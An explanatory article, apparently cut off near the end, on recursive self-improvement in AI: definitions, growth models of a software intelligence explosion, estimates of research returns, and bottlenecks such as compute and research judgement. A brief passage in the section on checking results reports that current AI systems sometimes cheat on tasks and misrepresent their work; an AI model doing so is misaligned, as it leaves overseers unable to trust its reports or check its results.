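# Self-improving AI and the economy: what it would mean and how near it is

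## What counts as self-improving AI?

Self-improving AI is artificial intelligence that helps build better artificial intelligence, which then helps build the next version. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, or RSI, but disagree about how much of the work the AI must do for the term to apply. According to the Associated Press article *What is recursive self-improvement* (2026), some of the companies that train the most capable models count any contribution an AI model makes to improving models, while others count only AI that pursues that goal fully autonomously. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines RSI strictly, as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor by itself, and says that no such system exists yet.

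Self-improving AI has existed for several years in the loose sense of the term. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that developers have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that produce the next. Self-improvement in the strict sense has not begun. Two people who agree on the facts about a company can therefore still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has arrived.

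### How a new model is made

A language model such as Claude is a very large network of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program, not a programmer, sets the weights by trial and correction. Much of the technical work at an AI developer is preparing, running and checking that training.

The work starts with data. Staff collect text, code and images, remove duplicates and junk, and commission worked examples for topics the collection covers poorly. An older model can do much of this, including grading documents for quality and writing new exercises whose answers a program can check.

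Pretraining comes next. The network learns to predict the next word or piece of a word, and each error leads to a small adjustment of its weights. A large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Most of the human labour goes into choosing the network's design, writing the code that spreads the calculation over the chips, and finding out why a job has crashed. AI can write that code, make it faster and look for the cause of a crash.

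A model that has only been pretrained can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Reinforcement learning turns it into a useful one. The model attempts tasks, a scoring method rewards the better attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make similar attempts more likely. The score can come from a person, an automatic test or a second model. In 2025, researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek and Tsinghua University proposed a judge model that writes its own principles and critiques for each answer and derives the reward from them, as Digital Trends reported in *DeepSeek readies the next AI disruption with self-improving models*.

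Staff then evaluate the candidate model by running it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule, and by looking for dangerous behaviour. Models can write test questions and mark answers here too. For example, Anthropic uses one Claude model to judge whether another has finished a user's coding task. Automating this step needs care because the marker may share the blind spots of the model it marks.

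At deployment, the company releases the model, monitors how people use it and reports failures to the people who prepare data. AI can sort those reports. The company also uses the model internally, sometimes before the public gets it, which turns the pipeline into a loop because the model can help develop its successor.

All these steps require what Anthropic calls engineering and research. Engineering covers code, infrastructure and the supervision of training runs. Research involves deciding which experiments to run, reading the results and choosing what to try next. Anthropic says Claude can already match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but lags well behind them at choosing goals.

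### Good's argument of 1965

The idea that such a loop could run away is older than any of this machinery. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, set it out in 1965, in a passage that Salvaggio (2026) quotes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that a machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. Good called such a machine ultraintelligent.
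2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine "is the last invention that man need ever make", a line that *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) repeats.

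Steps 1 to 3 are true almost by definition, so the argument depends on step 4, which Good thought would "unquestionably" follow. It follows only if the machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find, which is the condition for runaway growth. Good also treated design as the bottleneck, but a machine that designs a better chip still needs a factory to make it, and one that devises a better training method still needs computing power to test it. Finally, the argument starts with a machine that outperforms people at everything, whereas present models are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. It therefore explains little about the current stage of AI development, in which people still do the parts that machines can't.

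Some later writers pictured a program that edits itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that in the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described a "seed AI" whose improvements make it better at improving itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is the strictest version. It may rewrite any part of its own code, but Li, Li and Li (2026) explain that it must first prove that the rewrite increases expected utility, meaning the average payoff by the standard its makers gave it.

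Today, a model's abilities are stored in billions of numbers that neither people nor models can edit the way a programmer edits a program. Staff at an AI developer use one generation of models to write code, prepare data and run experiments for training the next, which they then use in the same way. Each new generation requires a training run, and the staff can stop the process. The "self" in "self-improvement" is therefore loose, and Salvaggio asks what exactly the word refers to.

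Good's text fits this arrangement well enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) interprets him as describing feedback in technological development as a whole, which can run through AI agents, people, automatic tests and computing equipment together. The paper also offers a useful test, which is whether the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. A growing share of AI labour does not by itself meet that test.

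### From assistance to a closed loop

In assisted research, the mildest form of the loop, people choose and run the research and AI speeds up parts of it. Anthropic describes how a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a short description of the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time until it had isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while the company estimates that such work normally takes two to three days.

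In AI-led research, AI plans and carries out a whole project while people set the goal and check the result. In April 2026 Anthropic published an example that used agents, which are models that take many steps using tools such as a program that runs code. The agents worked on an open question in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and problems with a clean score are the easiest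 to hand over to AI. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Full automation of AI research would mean that AI can design, train and test its successor without human work. Nobody has shown this. In an interview with Der Spiegel (2026), Yang imagines a person giving an AI a single instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and the AI breaking the work into smaller tasks by itself. Yang says that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results.

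*Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (The Rundown AI, 2026) compares the definitions that the big developers have written into their safety policies. Google DeepMind's threshold is full automation of a Google team that works on AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost. Anthropic's is replacing all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, or sharply accelerating development through automated research. OpenAI places fully automated AI research at its highest risk level. One of its indicators is sustained improvement across model generations in a fifth of the time that equivalent work took in 2024.

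The widest form of the loop extends beyond software. Better AI earns revenue and helps design chips. The revenue funds still better AI, which runs on the new chips. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve already does a small part of this. It generates variants of a program, scores them with a fixed evaluator and keeps the good ones, and it has improved hardware designs as well as algorithms, according to *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026). A complete version would also include chip factories and the power stations that supply the chips with electricity. These take years to build, so this loop is far slower than one that uses existing chips.

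### The five levels of September 2026

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a preprint that 35 Chinese researchers posted on 10 September 2026, cuts the subject up another way. Its authors, some of them at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, sort systems by the decisions that AI controls. The Rundown AI gives the levels as follows:

| Level | What the AI controls |
|---|---|
| 1 | It carries out upgrades that people designed |
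| 2 | It diagnoses its weak spots and decides how to fix them |
| 3 | It also decides what the model learns next |
| 4 | It also decides how the model adapts after deployment |
| 5 | It can redesign the improvement process itself |

Under the five-stage plan CNA describes in *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, improvements have to outlast the task and pass to successor systems, so a chatbot that corrects one reply does not qualify.

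A system can reach a high level without fully automating AI research. The preprint classifies 491 papers, placing 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, at Level 5, the highest, in a year when no developer had automated its research. A small program that rewrites its own rules for editing prompts could qualify for Level 5 without improving any leading model. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on robot skills, places its own loop at the first three levels, though the loop improves the skill, which is outside the model, rather than the model itself. Conversely, an AI that carried out ten thousand upgrades designed by people would stay at Level 1, however much time it saved. Even at Level 5, people can still set the objectives, guard the tests and veto a release.

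*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) also objects that a system's autonomy is different from the strength of the evidence for its improvement, and it grades the evidence separately. The lowest grade is adaptation within one task, followed by a lasting gain in capability and then a change to the improvement process that later versions inherit. The top grade requires a verified, measurable gain in the system's ability to make improvements. This grade is the most relevant to whether AI research will speed itself up.

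Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, doubts that the experiments in this field point toward full RSI. He notes that systems that improve through feedback have existed for decades, such as reinforcement learning and evolutionary computation, in which a program breeds and selects candidate solutions. He thinks it is far harder to create an AI that can do research on its own, develop its own training and hardware, and test the results under real conditions. Live Science published his comments in *Could AI ever build itself*, and UA.News summarised them in *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*.

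*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives notation that helps place this objection: *h* is a system's learned behaviour, *B* is the built-in assumptions that steer its learning, and *U* is the procedure that revises *B*. The feedback systems Bentley has in mind mostly change *h* repeatedly, while their makers' procedure for revising *B* stays the same. Recursion begins when the system also proposes a change to *U*. To judge such a change, one runs trial cycles under the new procedure and checks whether they produce better behaviour by the same outside criteria and on the same total budget.

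By that standard, Bentley is right about most of what researchers have built. The procedure that makes the improvements is almost always a fixed program, so "nothing improves the loop", as *MetaRSI / RSI2* puts it. Fixed tests also limit improvement. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) explains that once an agent that edits its own code has learned everything its test can distinguish, improvement slows or stalls. The Darwin Gödel Machine is one partial exception. It replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with experiments and keeps an archive of modified agents that take part in the next cycle, according to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026).

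The objection is weaker against the loop inside an AI developer. Researchers there use the current model while they rework the training methods, so they do change *U*. The harder task Bentley describes is changing *U* without humans, and the decades-old methods he cites give little reason to think that will be easy.

### Code share, uplift and acceleration

Claims about how far AI self-improvement has progressed tend to rest on one of three quantities. The code share is the fraction of a company's code that AI writes. Researcher uplift is how many times as much work a researcher gets done with AI as without it. Acceleration of progress is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in an earlier period, whatever the cause.

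A researcher at a hypothetical company works 40 hours a week and spends 20 of them writing code. An agent now writes 80% of that code. The researcher spends 4 hours writing the rest and 6 hours instructing the agent and checking its output, so coding takes 10 hours instead of 20. The same week's work now takes 30 hours, which gives an uplift of 40 ÷ 30, or about 1.33.

Suppose next that the company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index of capability, 5 from research and 5 from larger training runs on more chips. If the research contribution rises in proportion to the uplift, it goes from 5 points to 6.7. The total is then 11.7 points a year, or 1.17 times the earlier rate. In this example, a code share of 80% gives an uplift of a third, which speeds up overall progress by a sixth.

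The last figure can also change while the code share and the uplift stay the same. If the company buys enough chips to double their contribution to 10 points, the yearly gain rises to 16.7 points and the acceleration to 1.67. AI help then accounts for 1.7 of the 6.7 extra points, about a quarter.

Real figures can cause the same confusion. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality and overstate the gain in productivity. Salvaggio reports two figures of 80% for the company within a few sentences. One is the share of merged code that Claude wrote. The other is the share of a recent acceleration that METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, attributes to AI assistance "with substantial uncertainty". The first is a count of code and the second is an estimate of causes, so they need not be equal.

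## When does AI-driven research keep accelerating?

Economists studied the condition for Good's runaway growth long before language models existed, because improvements also get harder to find in farming and chipmaking. Several now apply Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation to AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from that model, gives a condition for runaway progress, and roughly estimates how close AI companies are to meeting it.

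### The growth equation

Let *A* stand for software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given set of chips can do. Let *R* stand for research effort. Software efficiency then grows at the rate

*g* = *c* · *R*^λ · *A*^(−β)

where *c* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) describes what happens when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress, and if it is lower, some of the extra effort duplicates work that others are doing. The exponent β (beta) describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the growth that a given amount of research can produce.

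As long as people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Suppose instead that AI does all of it and the number of chips stays fixed. Each doubling of *A* then lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in the place of *R* gives

*g* = *c* · *A*^(λ − β)

with a different constant. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as software improves. If λ is smaller, growth fades. The usual way to express this is the ratio *r* = λ/β, the returns to research, for which the threshold is 1. It has a practical meaning as well: *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

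Take λ = 1 and β = 0.8, so that *r* is 1.25. Each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.2, or 1.15, and the next doubling therefore takes 0.87 of the time of the last. With β = 1.25, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the two cases develop as follows, with *r* = 1 for comparison:

| | *r* = 1.25 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.8 |
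|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 6 months | 7.1 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3.4 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 28.5 months |
| First ten doublings together | 35 months | 60 months | 148 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. They take less than three years in one case and more than twelve in the other, yet the second doubling takes only two months longer in the slower case. Nobody can measure software efficiency precisely enough to be confident of such a small difference, so the early data would not be enough to tell which case applied.

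The ratio *r* determines whether growth speeds up, but not how sharply. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, *r* is again 1.25, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, so the acceleration is much gentler. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that the more agents and compute a company puts on a problem, the more loss and repetition it gets, which in this model means a low λ. He expects that in hindsight progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

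### Why the model reaches infinity

If *r* is 1.25, each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the last, by a fixed proportion, so infinitely many doublings would take a finite time, about 7.7 times as long as the first. If the first takes six months, software efficiency would become infinite after about 46 months.

No chip can do an infinite amount of work, so some assumption has to fail before then. The obvious candidate is the assumption that λ and β stay constant. There must be a limit to what software can get out of a given chip, and *r* falls toward zero near that limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares the infinite result to the singularities in models of physics, which show where a model must break down. So 46 months is the longest the model could stay valid, not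 a forecast of what happens then. The model could still be right about the thousandfold gain in the first 35 months.

The paper also points out that the equation leaves out the time each round of improvement takes. In the equation, every improvement feeds back at once, but in practice staff or agents must finish designing and training a new model before it can help with the next. If this always takes at least a month, at most twelve rounds fit into a year, and because each adds a finite amount, the year's total is finite however large the gains are. The total can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds shrink toward zero fast enough. For example, if they take a half, a quarter, an eighth of a month and so on, infinitely many fit into one month, but if they take a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the time they need has no upper bound and the total stays finite at every date.

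According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it is highly unlikely that anyone can make rounds arbitrarily short. If rounds have a minimum length, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, but it can still grow very fast. For example, if each round adds an amount proportional to the square of current capability, capability eventually outgrows any exponential, even if every round takes the same amount of time.

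### Forethought's argument for a software explosion

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used the growth equation to argue that AI progress could keep accelerating without any new chips.

The argument starts from the point when AI can do every task in AI research. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so a company that has finished training can use the same chips to run a very large number of copies. Eth and Davidson put the number at probably hundreds of thousands for a leading model of early 2025 and many millions within a few years. They estimate that software efficiency was doubling about every six months with human researchers, and guess that the added AI labour might cut this time to a month or two.

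The size of this initial jump depends on how much computing each AI researcher needs. If an AI had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson accept that the first such systems may need that much computing, but expect the amount to fall soon afterwards.

What happens after the jump depends on *r*, which the paper illustrates with an example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the pair finish it in a month and a half. If it takes six, they need three months. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last. In the growth equation with λ = 1, *r* is about 1.7 if the number of papers rises by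 half each time, and about 0.6 if it triples.

Full automation could still be dangerous with an *r* below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case where *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still becomes about 30 times as efficient within a year. They compare this, very roughly, to the current yearly gain from better software, better chips and higher spending combined, but here the gain would start from AI that can already do all AI research. With *r* at 3, the four doublings after the first month would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

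They discuss two obstacles, a shortage of computing power for experiments and the months that a training run takes. They argue that companies can address the second by using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. After a thirtyfold gain in training efficiency, a run could take a third as long and still produce the equivalent of ten times as much training. They conclude that long training runs would probably delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* is compatible with this but adds that training time must eventually reach a minimum, at which point the most extreme phase of the explosion ends.

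Eth and Davidson call a software explosion "at least decently likely" if nobody acts to prevent it, but say one can't be confident either way. Most of that doubt is about the value of *r*.

### How large are the returns to research?

Nobody has yet observed AI doing all the research, so estimates of *r* come from periods when people did it. In the growth equation, software efficiency grows at a steady rate only if *R*^λ rises just fast enough to offset the fall in *A*^(−β). When growth is steady, then, λ times the growth rate of *R* equals β times the growth rate of *A*, so *r* is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

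Eth and Davidson report such estimates for several fields from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch measured software efficiency by the computing or data needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and used the number of researchers in the field as a stand-in for research effort. Eth and Davidson added a cruder estimate for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an *r* of 4.

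| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Image recognition is the most relevant of these to modern AI, and its 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. Preliminary work at Epoch suggested that the value for language models was at least as high. Eth and Davidson then judged that better prompting, tools and fine-tuning might raise *r* by up to a factor of two, and that new abilities, which efficiency figures miss, might raise it by up to another factor of two. This gave them a range of 1 to 4, which they cut to 0.5 to 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips, because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year.

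So their final range includes the threshold of 1, and better arithmetic won't change that, because both parts of the ratio, software progress and research effort, are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly progress in language model software ranging from 1.5 times, for the pretraining of small models, to 10 times, for the whole development process. If research effort triples each year, the lowest estimate gives an *r* of about 0.4 and the highest gives 2.1. Research effort is no easier to measure, because a count of researchers gives a beginner the same weight as a leading scientist and ignores how many chips each of them has.

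A deeper problem is that the research workforce and computing power grew at the same time, so the historical record does not show how much progress researchers would have made without the extra computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. But Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

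Finally, a past average may not hold in the future. Even if *r* is above 1 now, it has to fall at some point, and nobody knows how far present software is from its limits. Davidson and Houlden's follow-up model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* treats the distance to those limits as a separate quantity, alongside *r* and the size of the initial jump.

### When AI does only part of the research

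In all these calculations research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency, because AI does everything. While people still do part of the work, a gain in software adds less. Suppose that a 1% rise in *A* raises *R* by *s*%. The growth equation becomes

*g* = *c* · *A*^(λ*s* − β)

and growth speeds up only if *r* × *s* is greater than 1. In words, each gain in AI must raise the speed of research enough to deliver the next gain at least as fast, even though the next gain is harder to find.

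If *r* is 1.25, *s* has to be above 0.8 for research to keep accelerating. If a doubling of software efficiency raises research effort by only a third, *s* is about 0.4 and *r* would have to be above 2.4, which is above Eth and Davidson's range for fixed chips.

The condition depends on how fast AI's contribution is growing, not on how large it already is. If a company's researchers get four times as much done with AI as without it, but each new model helps them no more than the last, *s* is zero. Progress then slows as ideas get harder to find, just as it would have without AI, but from a higher starting speed.

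### The models of Cunningham and colleagues

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* extends this condition step by step. Its nine authors, two of them at METR, avoid the term "RSI" because people use it to mean many different things. They instead study "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute.

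In Jones's model, only people do research, and the only feedback loop is from existing knowledge to new discoveries. In traditional industries, this loop has been far too weak to make progress accelerate, and keeping progress steady has required more and more researchers.

The next model adds AI capability, which depends on software efficiency and on the computing power used for training. Capability helps researchers find better software, and this closes what the paper calls the core feedback loop. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%, and the strength of the loop is the product of its links. If 1% more software efficiency gives 2% more capability, and 1% more capability gives 0.3% more research effort, a 1% gain in software comes back as 0.6% more research effort. That product is the *s* of the previous condition, so the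 paper's test is whether

*r* × (research effort's response to capability) × (capability's response to software efficiency)

is greater than 1.

A third version allows for bottlenecks. The test stays the same, but a shortage of human judgement, computing power or data can weaken the links as AI improves, so acceleration may begin and later stop.

A related paper models how this could happen when AI is good at improving only part of the software. Suppose that training an AI model involves two processes, each using half the computing, and that AI can speed up only one of them. If that process needs a tenth as much computing, the total falls to 55% of what it was. If it needs a millionth as much, the total is still just over half, so efficiency can at most double, and the result is a growth spurt. The paper predicts that AI will help most where checking an idea takes few resources, as in making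 a model run faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing a new kind of network.

They make a similar distinction between narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The core loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could get better and better at speeding up its own training while its usefulness to a hospital or a law firm grew at the old pace. The authors think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration, though a narrow system might also discover a method that makes AI learn better in general.

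The last model in the main sequence includes the loops through which revenue from AI pays for more chips and data. The paper adds the strength of these loops to that of the core loop, so together they can pass the threshold even when the core loop alone would fall short. How much automation this takes depends heavily on the assumptions. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* finds that automating only 13% of tasks could be enough for explosive economic growth, but that figure comes from a model in which the tasks left to people never hold back the rest.

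Another way to strengthen the loop, discussed in an appendix, is to make AI cheaper to run so that more agents can work on research. METR tested how agents' progress changes with spending, using a public contest to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. In the contest, each 1% gain in speed costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. The agents' first improvements cost much less, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. The curve of their progress against spending comes from a single run on one task, so it is weak evidence about research in general. If the pattern is typical, though, running more copies of the same model adds little by itself.

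### The rough calibration

Cunningham and colleagues needed three numbers to apply their test and had usable data for two. They set *r* at 1. For software progress, they used a 2024 estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. For research effort, they used Epoch AI's data on staff numbers and chips, which suggest that both have roughly tripled annually.

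The estimate of how much capability rises as software improves is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. A regression of the score on training compute implies that doubling compute adds about 4.5 points. Doubling software efficiency is assumed to have the same effect, since either doubling lets a company do twice as much effective training.

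How much research effort rises with capability is unknown, but they calculated that it would have to rise by about 15% for each additional ECI point for AI-driven research to keep accelerating. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

They then made a rough estimate of the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points. The paper concludes that the feedback loops are "not currently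 strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops appear to be getting stronger.

The 9% is more likely too high than too low. It rests on what staff believe about their own productivity, and the authors think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. The survey asked about people's own work, but research effort also includes experiments that use computing power and do not run faster when someone writes code faster. The survey was also published with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the one that supplies the 16 points. But an average since early 2025 hides any recent increase, and the authors believe the effect per point is rising.

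The conclusion that the loop is still too weak depends just as much on the value of *r*. If *r* were 2, the top of Eth and Davidson's range for fixed chips, the threshold would drop to about 8% per point, and the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would pass it. That gain would just meet the threshold at an *r* of about 1.8. A twofold gain, the top of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey, would need an *r* of about 3.6. The conclusion is therefore reasonable on present evidence, but it requires either a modest *r* or some scepticism about the fourfold figure.

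The calibration also leaves out the revenue loops, which the authors expect to be slower. At 9% per point, the core loop has a strength of about 0.56, so the other loops would need to add 0.44 to bring the total to 1, and nobody has estimated whether they do.

Research effort may be changing too fast for the older data to capture. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this out because they did not know how much of total spending it made up. If that share has become large, research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, and *r* is below 1 unless software progress has sped up to match.

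The paper has at least two versions. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites one from July 2026, and the latest known version, which contains these figures, dates from 15 September. In a note for METR about the paper, Cunningham and Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and said they hoped to keep improving the model. They also wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

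Much of the information needed is in AI companies' records. The paper proposes that they publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. It also proposes a cheap survey in which research managers estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

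## What could hold the acceleration back?

Anything AI does not speed up, such as a researcher's judgement or the chips that run experiments, can become a bottleneck that weakens the feedback loop and ends the acceleration.

### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

Suppose that coding takes up 40% of the time in a research project and AI makes it instant. The other 60% takes as long as before, so the project runs 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67, times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Doubling the speed of coding would make the project 1.25 times faster, and making coding ten times faster would make the project 1.56 times faster, so further improvements in coding would add little. To make the whole project ten times faster, AI would have to take over work that fills at least 90% of the time. To make it a hundred times faster, that share would have to be at least 99%.

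The figure of 1.67 assumes that the team keeps doing the same work in the same proportions. With code taking no time to write, the team would probably build better tools or try variants it used to skip, and so get more done. AI may also take over some of the other 60%. If the part left to people shrinks from 60% to 30% of the original time, the limit doubles to 3.3.

### Research judgement

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this shift into a growth model. In the model, better AI lets the same chips supply more research labour and shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. Those human tasks limit how much the extra labour can speed up research, and shrinking their share raises the limit. By the arithmetic above, if the human share halves with each doubling of the technology, the limit doubles each time and may never matter. If the share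 stops falling at 5%, research can't go more than 20 times faster, however many AI researchers a company runs.

Judgement about what to try next, which researchers call taste, is a likely candidate for that last 5%. Extra copies of a model with poor taste don't help much. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would have had little impact on the world. Nathan Lambert similarly predicts, in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, that AI will become far better than people at completing a code task or finding a bug, but that the software systems people work on will keep largely the same constraints.

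The reply is that taste is one more skill for AI to learn. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite a growth model in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough sets off an explosion, even though some tasks resist automation. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They also say that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would limit progress, so the model shows only that an explosion is possible.

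### Checking results

Cheap research labour also produces more claims to check. Suppose that agents propose 100 improvements to a training method, of which 5 work, and that a quick test passes 90% of the ideas that work and 10% of those that don't. On average, 4.5 ideas that work and 9.5 that don't would pass, so about two-thirds of the ideas that passed would be false leads. Ten times as many agents would produce ten times as many false leads to rule out.

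AI can do some of this sorting, and it has an advantage in AI research over most sciences because agents can make a change, run it and measure the effect. But its results are hard to trust. Chan and colleagues report that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and describe the reliable use of AI to oversee AI as an unsolved problem. Stricter automatic tests would help, but the strictest test of a new training method is a larger training run, so better checking often requires more computing power.

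### Experiment compute

AI research depends on experiments because researchers usually can't tell whether a training method works until they try it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly feed into a public product. The rest went to final training runs. If AI multiplies the number of researchers but not the number of chips, researchers may have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

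How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of another. Economists often use this formula:

*Y* = [½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

*Y* is research output, *K* is compute and *L* is labour, each starting at 1. The halves give the two inputs equal weight. With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

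*Y* = 1 ÷ (0.5/*K* + 0.5/*L*)

Now hold compute at 1. Ten times the labour gives 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or 1.82 times the output. Unlimited labour gives 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2 times. The sum is the same as for a project in which AI speeds up half of the time. A higher elasticity raises the ceiling quickly:

| Elasticity | Ten times the labour | A thousand times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
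| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |

When the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips is below 1, the two are complements and output has a ceiling. Above 1 they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. Early experience is a poor guide to the ceiling because, as the first column of results shows, a tenfold rise in labour gives similar results whether the ceiling is 6 or 1,000.

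Sceptics at Epoch AI took an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing and concluded that a software explosion would soon fizzle out. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that such studies typically cover periods when the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also count workers without adjusting for how smart or fast they are. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around an abundant input. These are good reasons to doubt that 0.7 applies to automated research, but they don't establish what the right value is.

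### Why two estimates from the same data disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to get a figure for AI research itself by looking at what companies bought. If chips become cheaper relative to staff, a company that wants research at the lowest cost will use more chips per employee. The size of that shift indicates how easily one replaces the other. Their equation is, in words,

ln(research compute per employee) = σ · ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

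With 27 yearly observations from four companies, they estimated σ at 2.58. That makes labour and compute easy substitutes, with no ceiling.

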